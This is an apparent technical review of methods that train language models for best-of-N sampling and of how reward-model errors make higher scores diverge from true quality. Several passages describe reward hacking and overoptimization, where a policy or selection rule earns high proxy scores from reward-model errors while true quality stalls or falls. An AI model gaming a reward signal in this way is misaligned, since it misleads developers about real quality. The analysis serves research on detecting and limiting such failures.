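| Method | Selected step | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100 | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
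| GRPO-Z | 450 | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| Winner-only credit, runner-up baseline | 250 | −1.45 | 8.55 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
| Rank weighting | 425 | −0.80 | 8.76 | 12.48 | 13.48 |
| TEA | 425 | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |
| Prefix-TEA | 450 | 0.40 | 9.69 | 13.59 | 14.55 |

At N = 128, TEA beat GRPO by 1.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 1.8. It beat the best rival designed for best-of-N by 1.21 points and GRPO-Z by 0.59. TEA scored higher than GRPO on 78% of prompts and higher than GRPO-Z on 63%.

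A developer would need about 360 completions from the GRPO model, or about 190 from the GRPO-Z model, to match the best of 128 from TEA. These figures are interpolated between measured values.

Prefix-TEA finished slightly behind TEA at every N, as one would expect if its extra variance outweighs its smaller bias.

Surprisingly, none of the five rival methods designed for best-of-N beat GRPO-Z at any N. Even with 128 completions per prompt instead of 64, the one that averages over smaller sets improved on GRPO by only 0.04 at N = 128. GRPO-Z is therefore the most important baseline for judging TEA.

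### Why the gain over GRPO is inflated

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts relative to others and how large the reward term is relative to the KL penalty, but, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues note, it leaves the relative weighting of reward levels within a prompt unchanged. The two changes alone raised the best-of-128 reward by 0.98.

Li and colleagues describe GRPO-Z as a control for the scale of the advantages, but it controls for scale only partly. GRPO's typical advantage is about one standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, or roughly 5 points in this experiment, while GRPO-Z's is 1 by construction. TEA's advantages have a standard deviation of about 3.2σ if the rewards are Gaussian, or roughly 16 points. Every method uses the same β, so the KL penalty is relatively weakest for TEA. Scale can't fully explain the results, because GRPO-Z and TEA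 both did better than GRPO, even though GRPO-Z has smaller advantages and TEA has larger ones. A cleaner test would divide TEA's advantages by their own standard deviation, or tune β separately for each method.

The choice of checkpoint also favored TEA over GRPO. On 500 held-out prompts, which include the original 250, TEA led GRPO by 1.34 at N = 128 with the selected checkpoints. When Li and colleagues compared all methods at step 450 instead, the lead fell to 0.99, because GRPO's final checkpoint was better than the one the validation rule had picked at step 100. TEA's lead over GRPO-Z fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.57.

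### Smaller rollout groups

TEA is mainly meant to train for a large N with few completions per prompt, so the runs with smaller groups are an important test. Li and colleagues extended the evaluation of these runs to N = 512.

| Group size m | GRPO at N = 128 | TEA at N = 128 | Gain at N = 128 | Gain at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.13 | 13.25 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 12.47 | 13.86 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
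| 64 | 12.15 | 13.72 | 1.57 | 1.52 |

With 16 completions per prompt, TEA reached 13.25, slightly above GRPO-Z with 64. This is one of the most encouraging results for the method, although there was no GRPO-Z run with 16 completions to compare it with.

TEA scored lower with m = 64 completions than with 32. Its gain over GRPO is larger at 64 only because GRPO's score dropped more, by 0.32. Larger groups should make GRPO's updates less noisy, so this drop probably reflects chance differences between training runs or in checkpoint selection. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling prompts and don't include either source of variation. TEA's lead of 0.59 over GRPO-Z is less than twice this drop, so it would be worth repeating both runs with several random seeds.

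### Other models, prompts and reward models

Li and colleagues also changed the policy, the prompts or the reward model in the main experiment, one at a time. The last column below divides the gain at N = 128 by the spread of GRPO's rewards, estimated as (V_128 − V_1)/c_128, so that gains can be compared across reward scales.

| Change | Gain over GRPO at N = 1 | Gain at N = 128 | Gain at N = 128, in GRPO spreads |
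|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B as the policy | 0.80 | 3.54 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as the policy | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.26 |
| Prompts from a helpful-dialogue dataset | 0.98 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| A Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

TEA beat GRPO in every setting. The gain was by far the largest for Qwen3-4B, where the best of 16 completions from TEA outscored the best of 128 from GRPO.

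The gain was smallest with the other reward model. That model's different scale explains only part of this, although Li and colleagues give it as the reason. Measured in spreads of the reward, the gain is still less than a third of the one in the main experiment, and at N = 256 its confidence interval includes zero. This result matters because the method depends on the shape of the upper tail, which can differ between reward models.

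None of these four experiments included GRPO-Z. In the main experiment, GRPO-Z accounted for most of the gain over GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gains in the table would remain if GRPO-Z were the baseline.

### Whether the tail term explains the gain

For Gaussian rewards, V_N = μ + σ c_N, so a gain from a wider distribution should grow with N, while a gain from shifting every reward upward should stay constant.

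| Comparison | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA over GRPO, main experiment | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
| TEA over GRPO-Z, main experiment | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| TEA over GRPO, Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 1.93 | 2.89 | 3.42 | 3.54 | 3.54 |

In the main experiment, the gain over GRPO is about the same at every N, and slightly larger for single completions than for the best of 128, so the whole distribution moved up. Li and colleagues see the same shift in a plot of rewards pooled across prompts, and conclude that the improvement isn't limited to a few exceptional completions.

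This kind of shift raises V_128, so it is a legitimate success for the surrogate. But GRPO is supposed to maximize average reward, and both TEA and GRPO-Z beat it on that measure by more than 1.5 points. GRPO's policy was evidently far from the best for its own objective. Most of TEA's gain over GRPO could therefore come from more effective optimization, as in the protein and code experiments described earlier, rather than from a better model of the tail.

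The comparison with GRPO-Z gives more support to the tail term. The two methods have nearly the same average reward, but TEA's lead grows from 0.13 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 16. The spread, estimated as before, is 5.06 for TEA and 4.88 for GRPO-Z. Both methods raised the mean, TEA by slightly more, but GRPO-Z narrowed the distribution while TEA kept nearly all of GRPO's spread of 5.12. Winner-only credit kept an even larger spread, 5.38, but its mean was about 2 points lower than TEA's.

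Beyond N = 16, however, TEA's lead over GRPO-Z stops growing. If the two policies differed only in the means and standard deviations of Gaussian rewards, the lead would grow from 0.61 at N = 16 to about 0.83 at N = 128, but the measured lead at N = 128 is 0.59. Sampling noise could explain part of the shortfall, since each prompt has only two groups of 128. Still, TEA's advantage seems to come from completions around the 94th percentile rather than the more extreme ones that a target of 128 should favor.

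Qwen3-4B shows the clearest sign that TEA gives a wider distribution than GRPO. Up to N = 64, TEA's gain over GRPO is close to 0.8 + 1.1c_N, and the estimated spread is 4.40 for TEA and 3.34 for GRPO. The reported results for Qwen3-4B don't include the untrained model, so TEA may have widened the distribution, or GRPO may have narrowed it while TEA left it unchanged. The second explanation would be consistent with the damage to the upper tail that Wang and Ying found in image generators trained with GRPO-style methods.

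### A lower target works better

The target N sets the coefficient κ_N, which determines how strongly TEA favors a wide tail. If the surrogate is accurate, training with a target of 512 should give the highest best-of-512 reward. Li and colleagues tested this with groups of 64.

| Target N | κ_N | Gain over GRPO at N = 32 | Gain at N = 128 | Gain at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
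| 256 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 512 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The target of 128 gave the best results at every N, including 512. Li and colleagues conclude that the target is a tunable setting for how much to emphasize the tail, and that a developer shouldn't simply set it to the number of completions used at deployment. They suggest that a higher target makes the update noisier because it puts more weight on an uncertain estimate of the tail's spread.

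Milder targets also helped with other methods. Walder and Karkhanis got a better pass@16 by training for k = 8 than by training for k = 16. In *OrderGrad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with an objective that averages the top few rewards in each set instead of only the highest one. This improved pass@k, and they expect the averaging to reduce noise while still favoring the upper tail.

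Raising the target from 128 to 512 cuts the gain at N = 512 by 70%, and noise alone seems too weak to explain such a steep decline. The same change raises κ_N by only a third and the theoretical bound on the variance by 29%. For Gaussian rewards, it moves the level above which completions get positive weight from 1.50σ to 1.60σ above the mean. Differences between training runs may have contributed, and several runs at each target would show whether the decline is real.

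GRPO-Z gained 0.98 over GRPO at N = 128. In the table, TEA gains more than that with a target of 128 but less with a target of 256 or 512. Its lead over GRPO-Z therefore depends on the target, which a developer can't derive from the deployment N. The lowest published target is 128, so a lower one might work even better.

### Agreement with the true gradient

A separate test measured how closely each method's update points in the direction that would raise V_128 fastest. For each prompt, Li and colleagues took 512 completions from the original Llama model and treated their rewards as the complete reward distribution. This let them compute the exact best-of-128 advantage of every completion without assuming a Gaussian tail. They used these advantages to compute an ideal update, then compared it with the update each method would make from a group of m completions.

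The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The calculation covered the model's last transformer block, which has about 61 million parameters, and left out the KL penalty. The results are averages over 32 prompts and five random seeds.

| Method | m = 16 | m = 64 | m = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
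| Winner-only credit, runner-up baseline | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rank weighting | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| GRPO | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

TEA was closest to the ideal direction at every group size tested, which is the most direct evidence that the Gaussian tail fit produces useful weights on real rewards. GRPO improved little with more completions because it estimates the gradient of a different quantity, the average reward.

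However, high similarity doesn't guarantee good training results. Dividing all of a prompt's advantages by the same number doesn't change the direction of its update, so for any single prompt GRPO-Z has the same low similarity as GRPO. GRPO-Z still trained a better model than winner-only credit and rank weighting did, though their similarities were about three times as high. The test also applies only to the start of training, before any method has changed the policy, and doesn't account for the length of the updates or the balance between prompts.

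### Response length and a separate AI judge

TEA doesn't appear to have raised its scores by making the policy more verbose, which can work because reward models sometimes prefer longer answers. In the main experiment, its completions were about 3% shorter on average than those of GRPO and GRPO-Z. These averages include all sampled completions, though, so the comparison could be different for the highest-scoring ones.

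Li and colleagues also used DeepSeek-v4 Pro, a language model from another developer, to compare the selected responses. For each of the 250 prompts, they gave it one response from each of two methods, in random order. They instructed it to prioritize correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and safety over length.

When the judge compared the best of 128 completions from each method, it chose TEA over GRPO by 152 to 98, over the best rival by 145 to 105, and over GRPO-Z by 136 to 114. If two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 152 to 98 would occur less than 0.1% of the time, but one as uneven as 136 to 114 would occur about 18% of the time. The results therefore support TEA's advantage over GRPO but leave its advantage over GRPO-Z uncertain.

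TEA also won every other judge comparison with GRPO, receiving between 54.8% and 64.4% of the choices. Larger reward gains did not reliably lead to higher win rates. The reward gain was largest with Qwen3-4B, where TEA received 57.6% of the choices, and smallest with the alternative reward model, where it received 63.2%.

### Later work on the same problem

No independent replication of TEA seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Takashiro and colleagues didn't include TEA in their June comparisons, nor did Ramasubramanian and colleagues in September. Wang and Ying cite TEA in their November paper, but their main experiments compare their own method with standard training methods for image generators.

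That method, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), offers an indirect comparison. It maximizes a weighted sum of V_k over many values of k, all smaller than the rollout group, so it needs no tail model. A developer can choose how quickly the weights rise or fall with k. QUPO's advantages are the sum of the centered max@k advantages described earlier, with the same weights.

Wang and Ying trained the same image generator with QUPO and with FlowGRPO, a GRPO-style method, and tested both on difficult prompts that specified several objects.

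| Images per prompt | Original model | FlowGRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.219 | 0.229 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.479 | 0.533 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.647 | 0.700 |

QUPO's lead over FlowGRPO grew from 0.01 with one image to 0.05 with 128, and QUPO stayed ahead of the original model throughout. On a second set of prompts, QUPO led the original model by only 0.002 at 128 images, while FlowGRPO trailed it by 0.031. QUPO thus preserved the upper tail well enough to help at N = 128 without extrapolating beyond the rollout group. Testing whether TEA's extrapolation adds anything to this approach would require training the same language model with each method, using the same group size and normalized GRPO as the baseline.

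## When a higher reward score is not a better answer

Forecasting V_N and training to raise it both concern the reward model's score. How much quality improves when the score rises depends on the reward model's errors. In the simplest case, best-of-N always improves the answer, but by less than the score rises. In other cases, true quality peaks at a small N and then falls, sometimes below that of a randomly chosen completion.

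### When score and quality are jointly Gaussian

Suppose that, for one prompt, the score R and the true quality T are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Let μ_R, μ_T, σ_R and σ_T be their means and standard deviations. We can then split quality into a part that the score predicts and a remainder:

T = μ_T + ρ σ_T (R − μ_R)/σ_R + e,

where e has mean zero and is independent of R. Best-of-N looks only at R, so e still averages zero for the winner. The winner's score is on average c_N standard deviations above the mean, which gives

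expected true quality of the winner = μ_T + ρ σ_T c_N.

Quality therefore grows with N as the score does, but scaled down by ρ. With ρ = 0.7, best-of-100 raises quality by 1.76σ_T, about as much as best-of-16 would with a perfect score. With ρ = 0.5, best-of-100 raises quality about as much as best-of-6 would with a perfect score, and best-of-10,000 about as much as best-of-23 would.

The winner's score tends to overstate its quality. If the score equals true quality plus an independent error, only a fraction ρ² of the winner's gain in score is a gain in quality, and the rest is favorable error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

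Training on V_N can therefore raise scores while lowering quality. If quality and error both have standard deviation 1, the expected score gain at N = 128 is 3.67 and the expected quality gain is 1.83. If training doubles the standard deviation of the error and leaves the distribution of quality unchanged, the score gain rises to 5.80 but the quality gain falls to 1.16.

### How the shape of the errors matters

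Under the joint Gaussian model, more completions always help. Gui and colleagues instead assume that true quality is bounded and that the score is quality plus an independent error. They show that whether more completions help then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

The reason is easiest to see when an answer is either correct (quality 1) or incorrect (quality 0), and half of all completions are correct. A score of s can come from a correct answer with an error of s − 1, or from an incorrect answer with an error of s. If f is the density of the errors, the odds that the answer is correct are

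f(s − 1) / f(s).

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are exp(s − ½), which grow without limit as the score rises. An incorrect answer needs a slightly larger error than a correct one to reach the same score, and a slightly larger error is much less likely far out in a Gaussian tail.

A Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides. With a scale of 1, an error of s is e times less likely than an error of s − 1, for any s of at least 1. The odds therefore stay at e to 1 once the score passes 1, and a higher score gives no further information about whether the answer is correct.

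With power-law errors, the two densities become nearly equal as s grows. A Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom is 2.9 times as likely to be 2 as to be 3, but only 1.04 times as likely to be 99 as to be 100. An extremely high score is then almost entirely due to error, so the chance that the answer is correct returns to its starting value of one half.

Averaging over the winner's score gives the chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer:

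| N | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |

The Student-t column peaks at N = 11. At N = 10 it's indistinguishable from the Laplace column, so a developer who tested only small values of N would see no sign of the later decline.

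The same three outcomes hold for any bounded quality T. With Gaussian errors, the winner's quality approaches the highest possible value, though slowly. With Laplace errors of scale b, it levels off at E[T exp(T/b)] / E[exp(T/b)], which lies between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average. Gui and colleagues also show that a higher score never predicts lower quality, whatever the distribution of true quality, if and only if the logarithm of the error density is concave. Gaussian and Laplace densities satisfy this condition, but power laws don't.

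A stronger correlation between score and quality delays the decline in quality but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with Student-t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32. Quality then fell by 0.30 standard deviations between the best N and N = 512, instead of 0.50. Quality also eventually returns to the average if a very small share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian. If one completion in 100,000 has a heavy-tailed error, the decline may not be visible until N is in the tens of thousands.

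*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) makes the related argument that a KL penalty during training doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. To see why, suppose errors exceed t with probability t^(−a), and a policy moves a share 1/√t of its probability to completions with errors above t. The average score rises by about √t or more, while the KL divergence is of order (log t)/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The policy can thus earn a very high score with almost no penalty, while its average quality hardly changes.

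### Errors that are largest on bad answers

Gaussian errors are safe only if they have the same spread for good and bad answers. Suppose half of all completions are correct, and scores are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one 71% of the time, so the reward model looks useful.

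An answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being correct, compared with 37% at a score of 4 and under 2% at 6. Best-of-4 returns a correct answer 64% of the time, but best-of-100 does so only 45% of the time, which is worse than picking a completion at random. The rate falls to 21% at N = 1,000 and 6% at N = 10,000.

As in the mixtures of Gaussians described earlier, most answers with high enough scores come from the group with the larger standard deviation, regardless of the groups' means. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any bounded measure of quality, the quality of the selected answer approaches the level with the noisiest scores as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N with a large enough N does worse than choosing at random.

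They confirmed it in simulations where errors were largest for the worst answers. In the most severe case, quality peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations at N = 512. In a milder case that also failed, the score ranked pairs of completions correctly 83% of the time, so high accuracy on ordinary pairs does not guarantee that the score will select good answers at large N.

Real reward models can have this pattern, as the RAMO scores for mathematics solutions showed.

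### How often real reward models fail at the top

To find out how common bad upper tails are, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses to each prompt and a record of which are correct. The responses come from four language models and cover five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

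For each pair, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate than the full 32 in six pairs, all of them in programming.

| Reward model | Correct program outscores incorrect one | Top four minus average, in points | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
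| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of these six reward models ranked correct programs below incorrect ones more often than not. Their failures were therefore not limited to the extreme tail, and best-of-N was harmful from the second completion onward. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall.

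The top-ranked incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often contained documentation for the requested function. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B as the reward model, the top four were 13.0 points more accurate than average for Llama-3-8B's programs but 12.7 points less accurate for Claude 3 Haiku's. A reward model that improves accuracy with one policy may therefore reduce it with another.

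Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could use tail quality to decide when to limit N. They split the prompts in half. They measured tail quality and chose a limit on one half, then measured the limit's benefit on the other. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests, and the limit clearly helped in nine. They scored each predictor by AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a test where the limit helped than to one where it didn't.

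| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy among the top four, relative to average | 0.983 |
| Low accuracy at ranking pairs | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tail quality and ranking accuracy both did very well, and the difference between them is within the statistical uncertainty. With only nine positive cases, nearly all in one task, the study can't show which would work better on other tasks. The spread of the scores, which can be computed without labels, didn't help.

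The data stop at N = 32, but a separate experiment went to N = 256. Four reward models scored Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to two sets of mathematics problems. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as intended, accuracy did not show a statistically clear fall for any of them. One model failed when it received only the answer, with accuracy peaking at N = 4 and falling 6 points by N = 256.

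### What a Gaussian fit to the scores can reveal

A Gaussian tail fit forecasts the winner's score from reward scores alone, so it can't estimate ρ, the correlation between score and true quality. Two reward models can have the same Gaussian score distribution, and therefore the same forecast, even if ρ is 0.9 for one and zero for the other. At N = 100, selecting the top-scoring answer raises expected quality by 2.26σ_T with the first model and doesn't raise it with the second.

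If quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the far upper tail of the scores has the same shape as the tail of the errors. Scores that stay close to Gaussian are then evidence against heavy-tailed errors, at least over the range the sample covers.

That inference fails if the errors depend on quality. In the example with wider scores for incorrect answers, the far upper tail consists almost entirely of incorrect answers, so it closely follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A Q-Q plot would be nearly straight in that tail, and the forecast of a winning score there would be accurate, even though the winning answer would almost certainly be wrong.

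The Gaussian fit is much more useful when completions are labeled as correct or incorrect, because a developer can then fit the upper tail of each group separately. If the incorrect group has the larger σ, accuracy will eventually fall as N grows, and Yano and colleagues' crossover formula gives a rough estimate of when. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above s against s. A curve that keeps getting steeper indicates Gaussian-like errors, a straight line indicates exponential ones, and a curve that flattens out indicates a heavy tail.

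### Overoptimization and the amount of preference data

Reward overoptimization occurs when pushing a score higher makes true quality worse. In the standard experiment, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold score first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The joint Gaussian formula accounts for the rise, since c_N also grows roughly like the square root of the KL divergence, but it does not account for the decline.

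Gao and his co-authors found no simple rule for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their model has a large collection of possible responses with independent Gaussian qualities of standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K. The gain in expected quality is then at most

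σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the KL bound given earlier. The limit from M takes three steps.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which an average of at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt.
2. The comparisons carry no information about the other responses, whose expected quality remains average.
3. No selection rule can therefore do better than picking the best relevant response that appeared in a comparison. The argument that bounds c_N by √(2 log N) then gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

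Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses gives their full ranking. Choosing the best relevant response then gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when K is large enough. For large M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. A similar result holds when the comparisons contain random mistakes.

To test the prediction, they used the Nemotron model from their Q-Q plots as the gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For each proxy, they selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. They then fitted a straight line to these peaks against several functions of M. The smallest proxy gave these results:

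| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M, the top two rows, because they are almost perfectly correlated over this range of M (R² of about 0.998). Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise, while log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

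In the theory, comparisons are informative only about the responses they include, but the experiment tested the proxies only on new responses, so they had to generalize from other prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. The measured gains may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

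The theory implies that the useful KL divergence grows like log M. Since best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − 1, the useful N grows like a power of M, so a developer who collects more preference data can use a larger N. The theory doesn't determine the best N, because nobody can measure p directly and the bounds are far apart. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the upper limit corresponds to an N of about 16,000 and the achievable gain to an N of about 20. Developers still have to find the best N by testing with labels or a stronger judge, and repeat the test whenever the reward model changes.

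More data also pays off slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 12%.

### Limiting N

The most direct remedy is to stop at the N where true quality peaks. Finding that N requires a set of completions with both scores and quality labels, but the system then saves computation by generating fewer completions. In the study of 65 pairs, limiting N where the top four looked bad raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad pairs and 0.85 points across all 65.

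*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the peak from labeled data. Let q(u) be the average true quality of completions at score quantile u. Setting the derivative of the winner's expected quality with respect to N to zero gives

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0,

and HedgeTune solves this equation numerically. The paper justifies the search with a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove this only when q itself changes direction at most once, and that condition is necessary. Suppose completions are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and incorrect otherwise. Best-of-N is then correct 61% of the time at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the later recovery.

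Such a curve can arise from averaging over easy and hard prompts, so it's safer to compute quality at every N the labeled data allow.

### Softer selection rules

Soft best-of-N generates N completions and picks completion i with probability proportional to exp(R_i/λ), where R_i is the completion's reward and λ is a temperature. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large one makes the choice almost uniformly random. For the four rewards in the first section (1.2, −0.4, 2.7 and 0.9) and λ = 1, the highest-scoring completion is chosen 70% of the time, and the expected score is 2.16 instead of 2.7.

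As N grows at a fixed λ, the distribution of the selected completion approaches the policy that optimizes the KL-penalized objective with β = λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks like 1/N. Extra completions therefore bring the selection closer to that policy without pushing it ever further into the upper tail of the reward distribution, where reward-model errors are most harmful.

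*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with another language model judging harmlessness. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N became less harmless at large N, and soft selection reduced this decline. The differences were small, however, with all the weak model's results between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also derives a better guarantee for ordinary best-of-N than for soft selection when the reward model has no errors, because softening then only discards good answers.

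Soft selection uses as much computation as best-of-N and adds a temperature that a developer has to tune, preferably with labels. It also depends on the scale of the scores unless the system first converts them to ranks. Gui and colleagues tested a rank-based version, which gained 9.2 points in the six bad pairs, about as much as limiting N. Limiting N requires less computation for similar accuracy.

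Pessimistic selection, as *Best-of-Tails* describes it, scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and chooses each completion with probability proportional to its reward. A completion with a reward of 1 is only twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.5, whereas soft best-of-N with λ = 0.1 would make it 148 times as likely. Pessimistic selection protects against misleading scores, but in the *Best-of-Tails* experiments the improvement stopped early as N grew, even where the reward model was reliable enough to justify a larger N.

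*Best-of-Tails* itself, published in March 2026, chooses between these two rules separately for each prompt. It estimates a tail index κ from the highest √N scores and sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant, by default the median κ across prompts. A completion with reward r gets the weight (1 + (α − 1) r/λ)^(1/(α−1)). As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 it's linear, as in pessimistic selection. A high κ means that many scores lie close to the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail. This isn't the same as heavy-tailed errors.

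On mathematics, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks with N up to 1,024, *Best-of-Tails* reached higher true quality than pessimistic selection and avoided the decline that best-of-N shows at large N. The main doubt is whether scores alone can show when caution is needed. Many scores near the maximum might mean that the reward model overrates the answers or that the prompt is easy. The spread of the highest scores failed as a warning sign in the 65-pair study, but that study used a different measure and couldn't include *Best-of-Tails* because the dataset lacks suitably scaled rewards. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 completions, and it can be wrong when the score distribution has several peaks.
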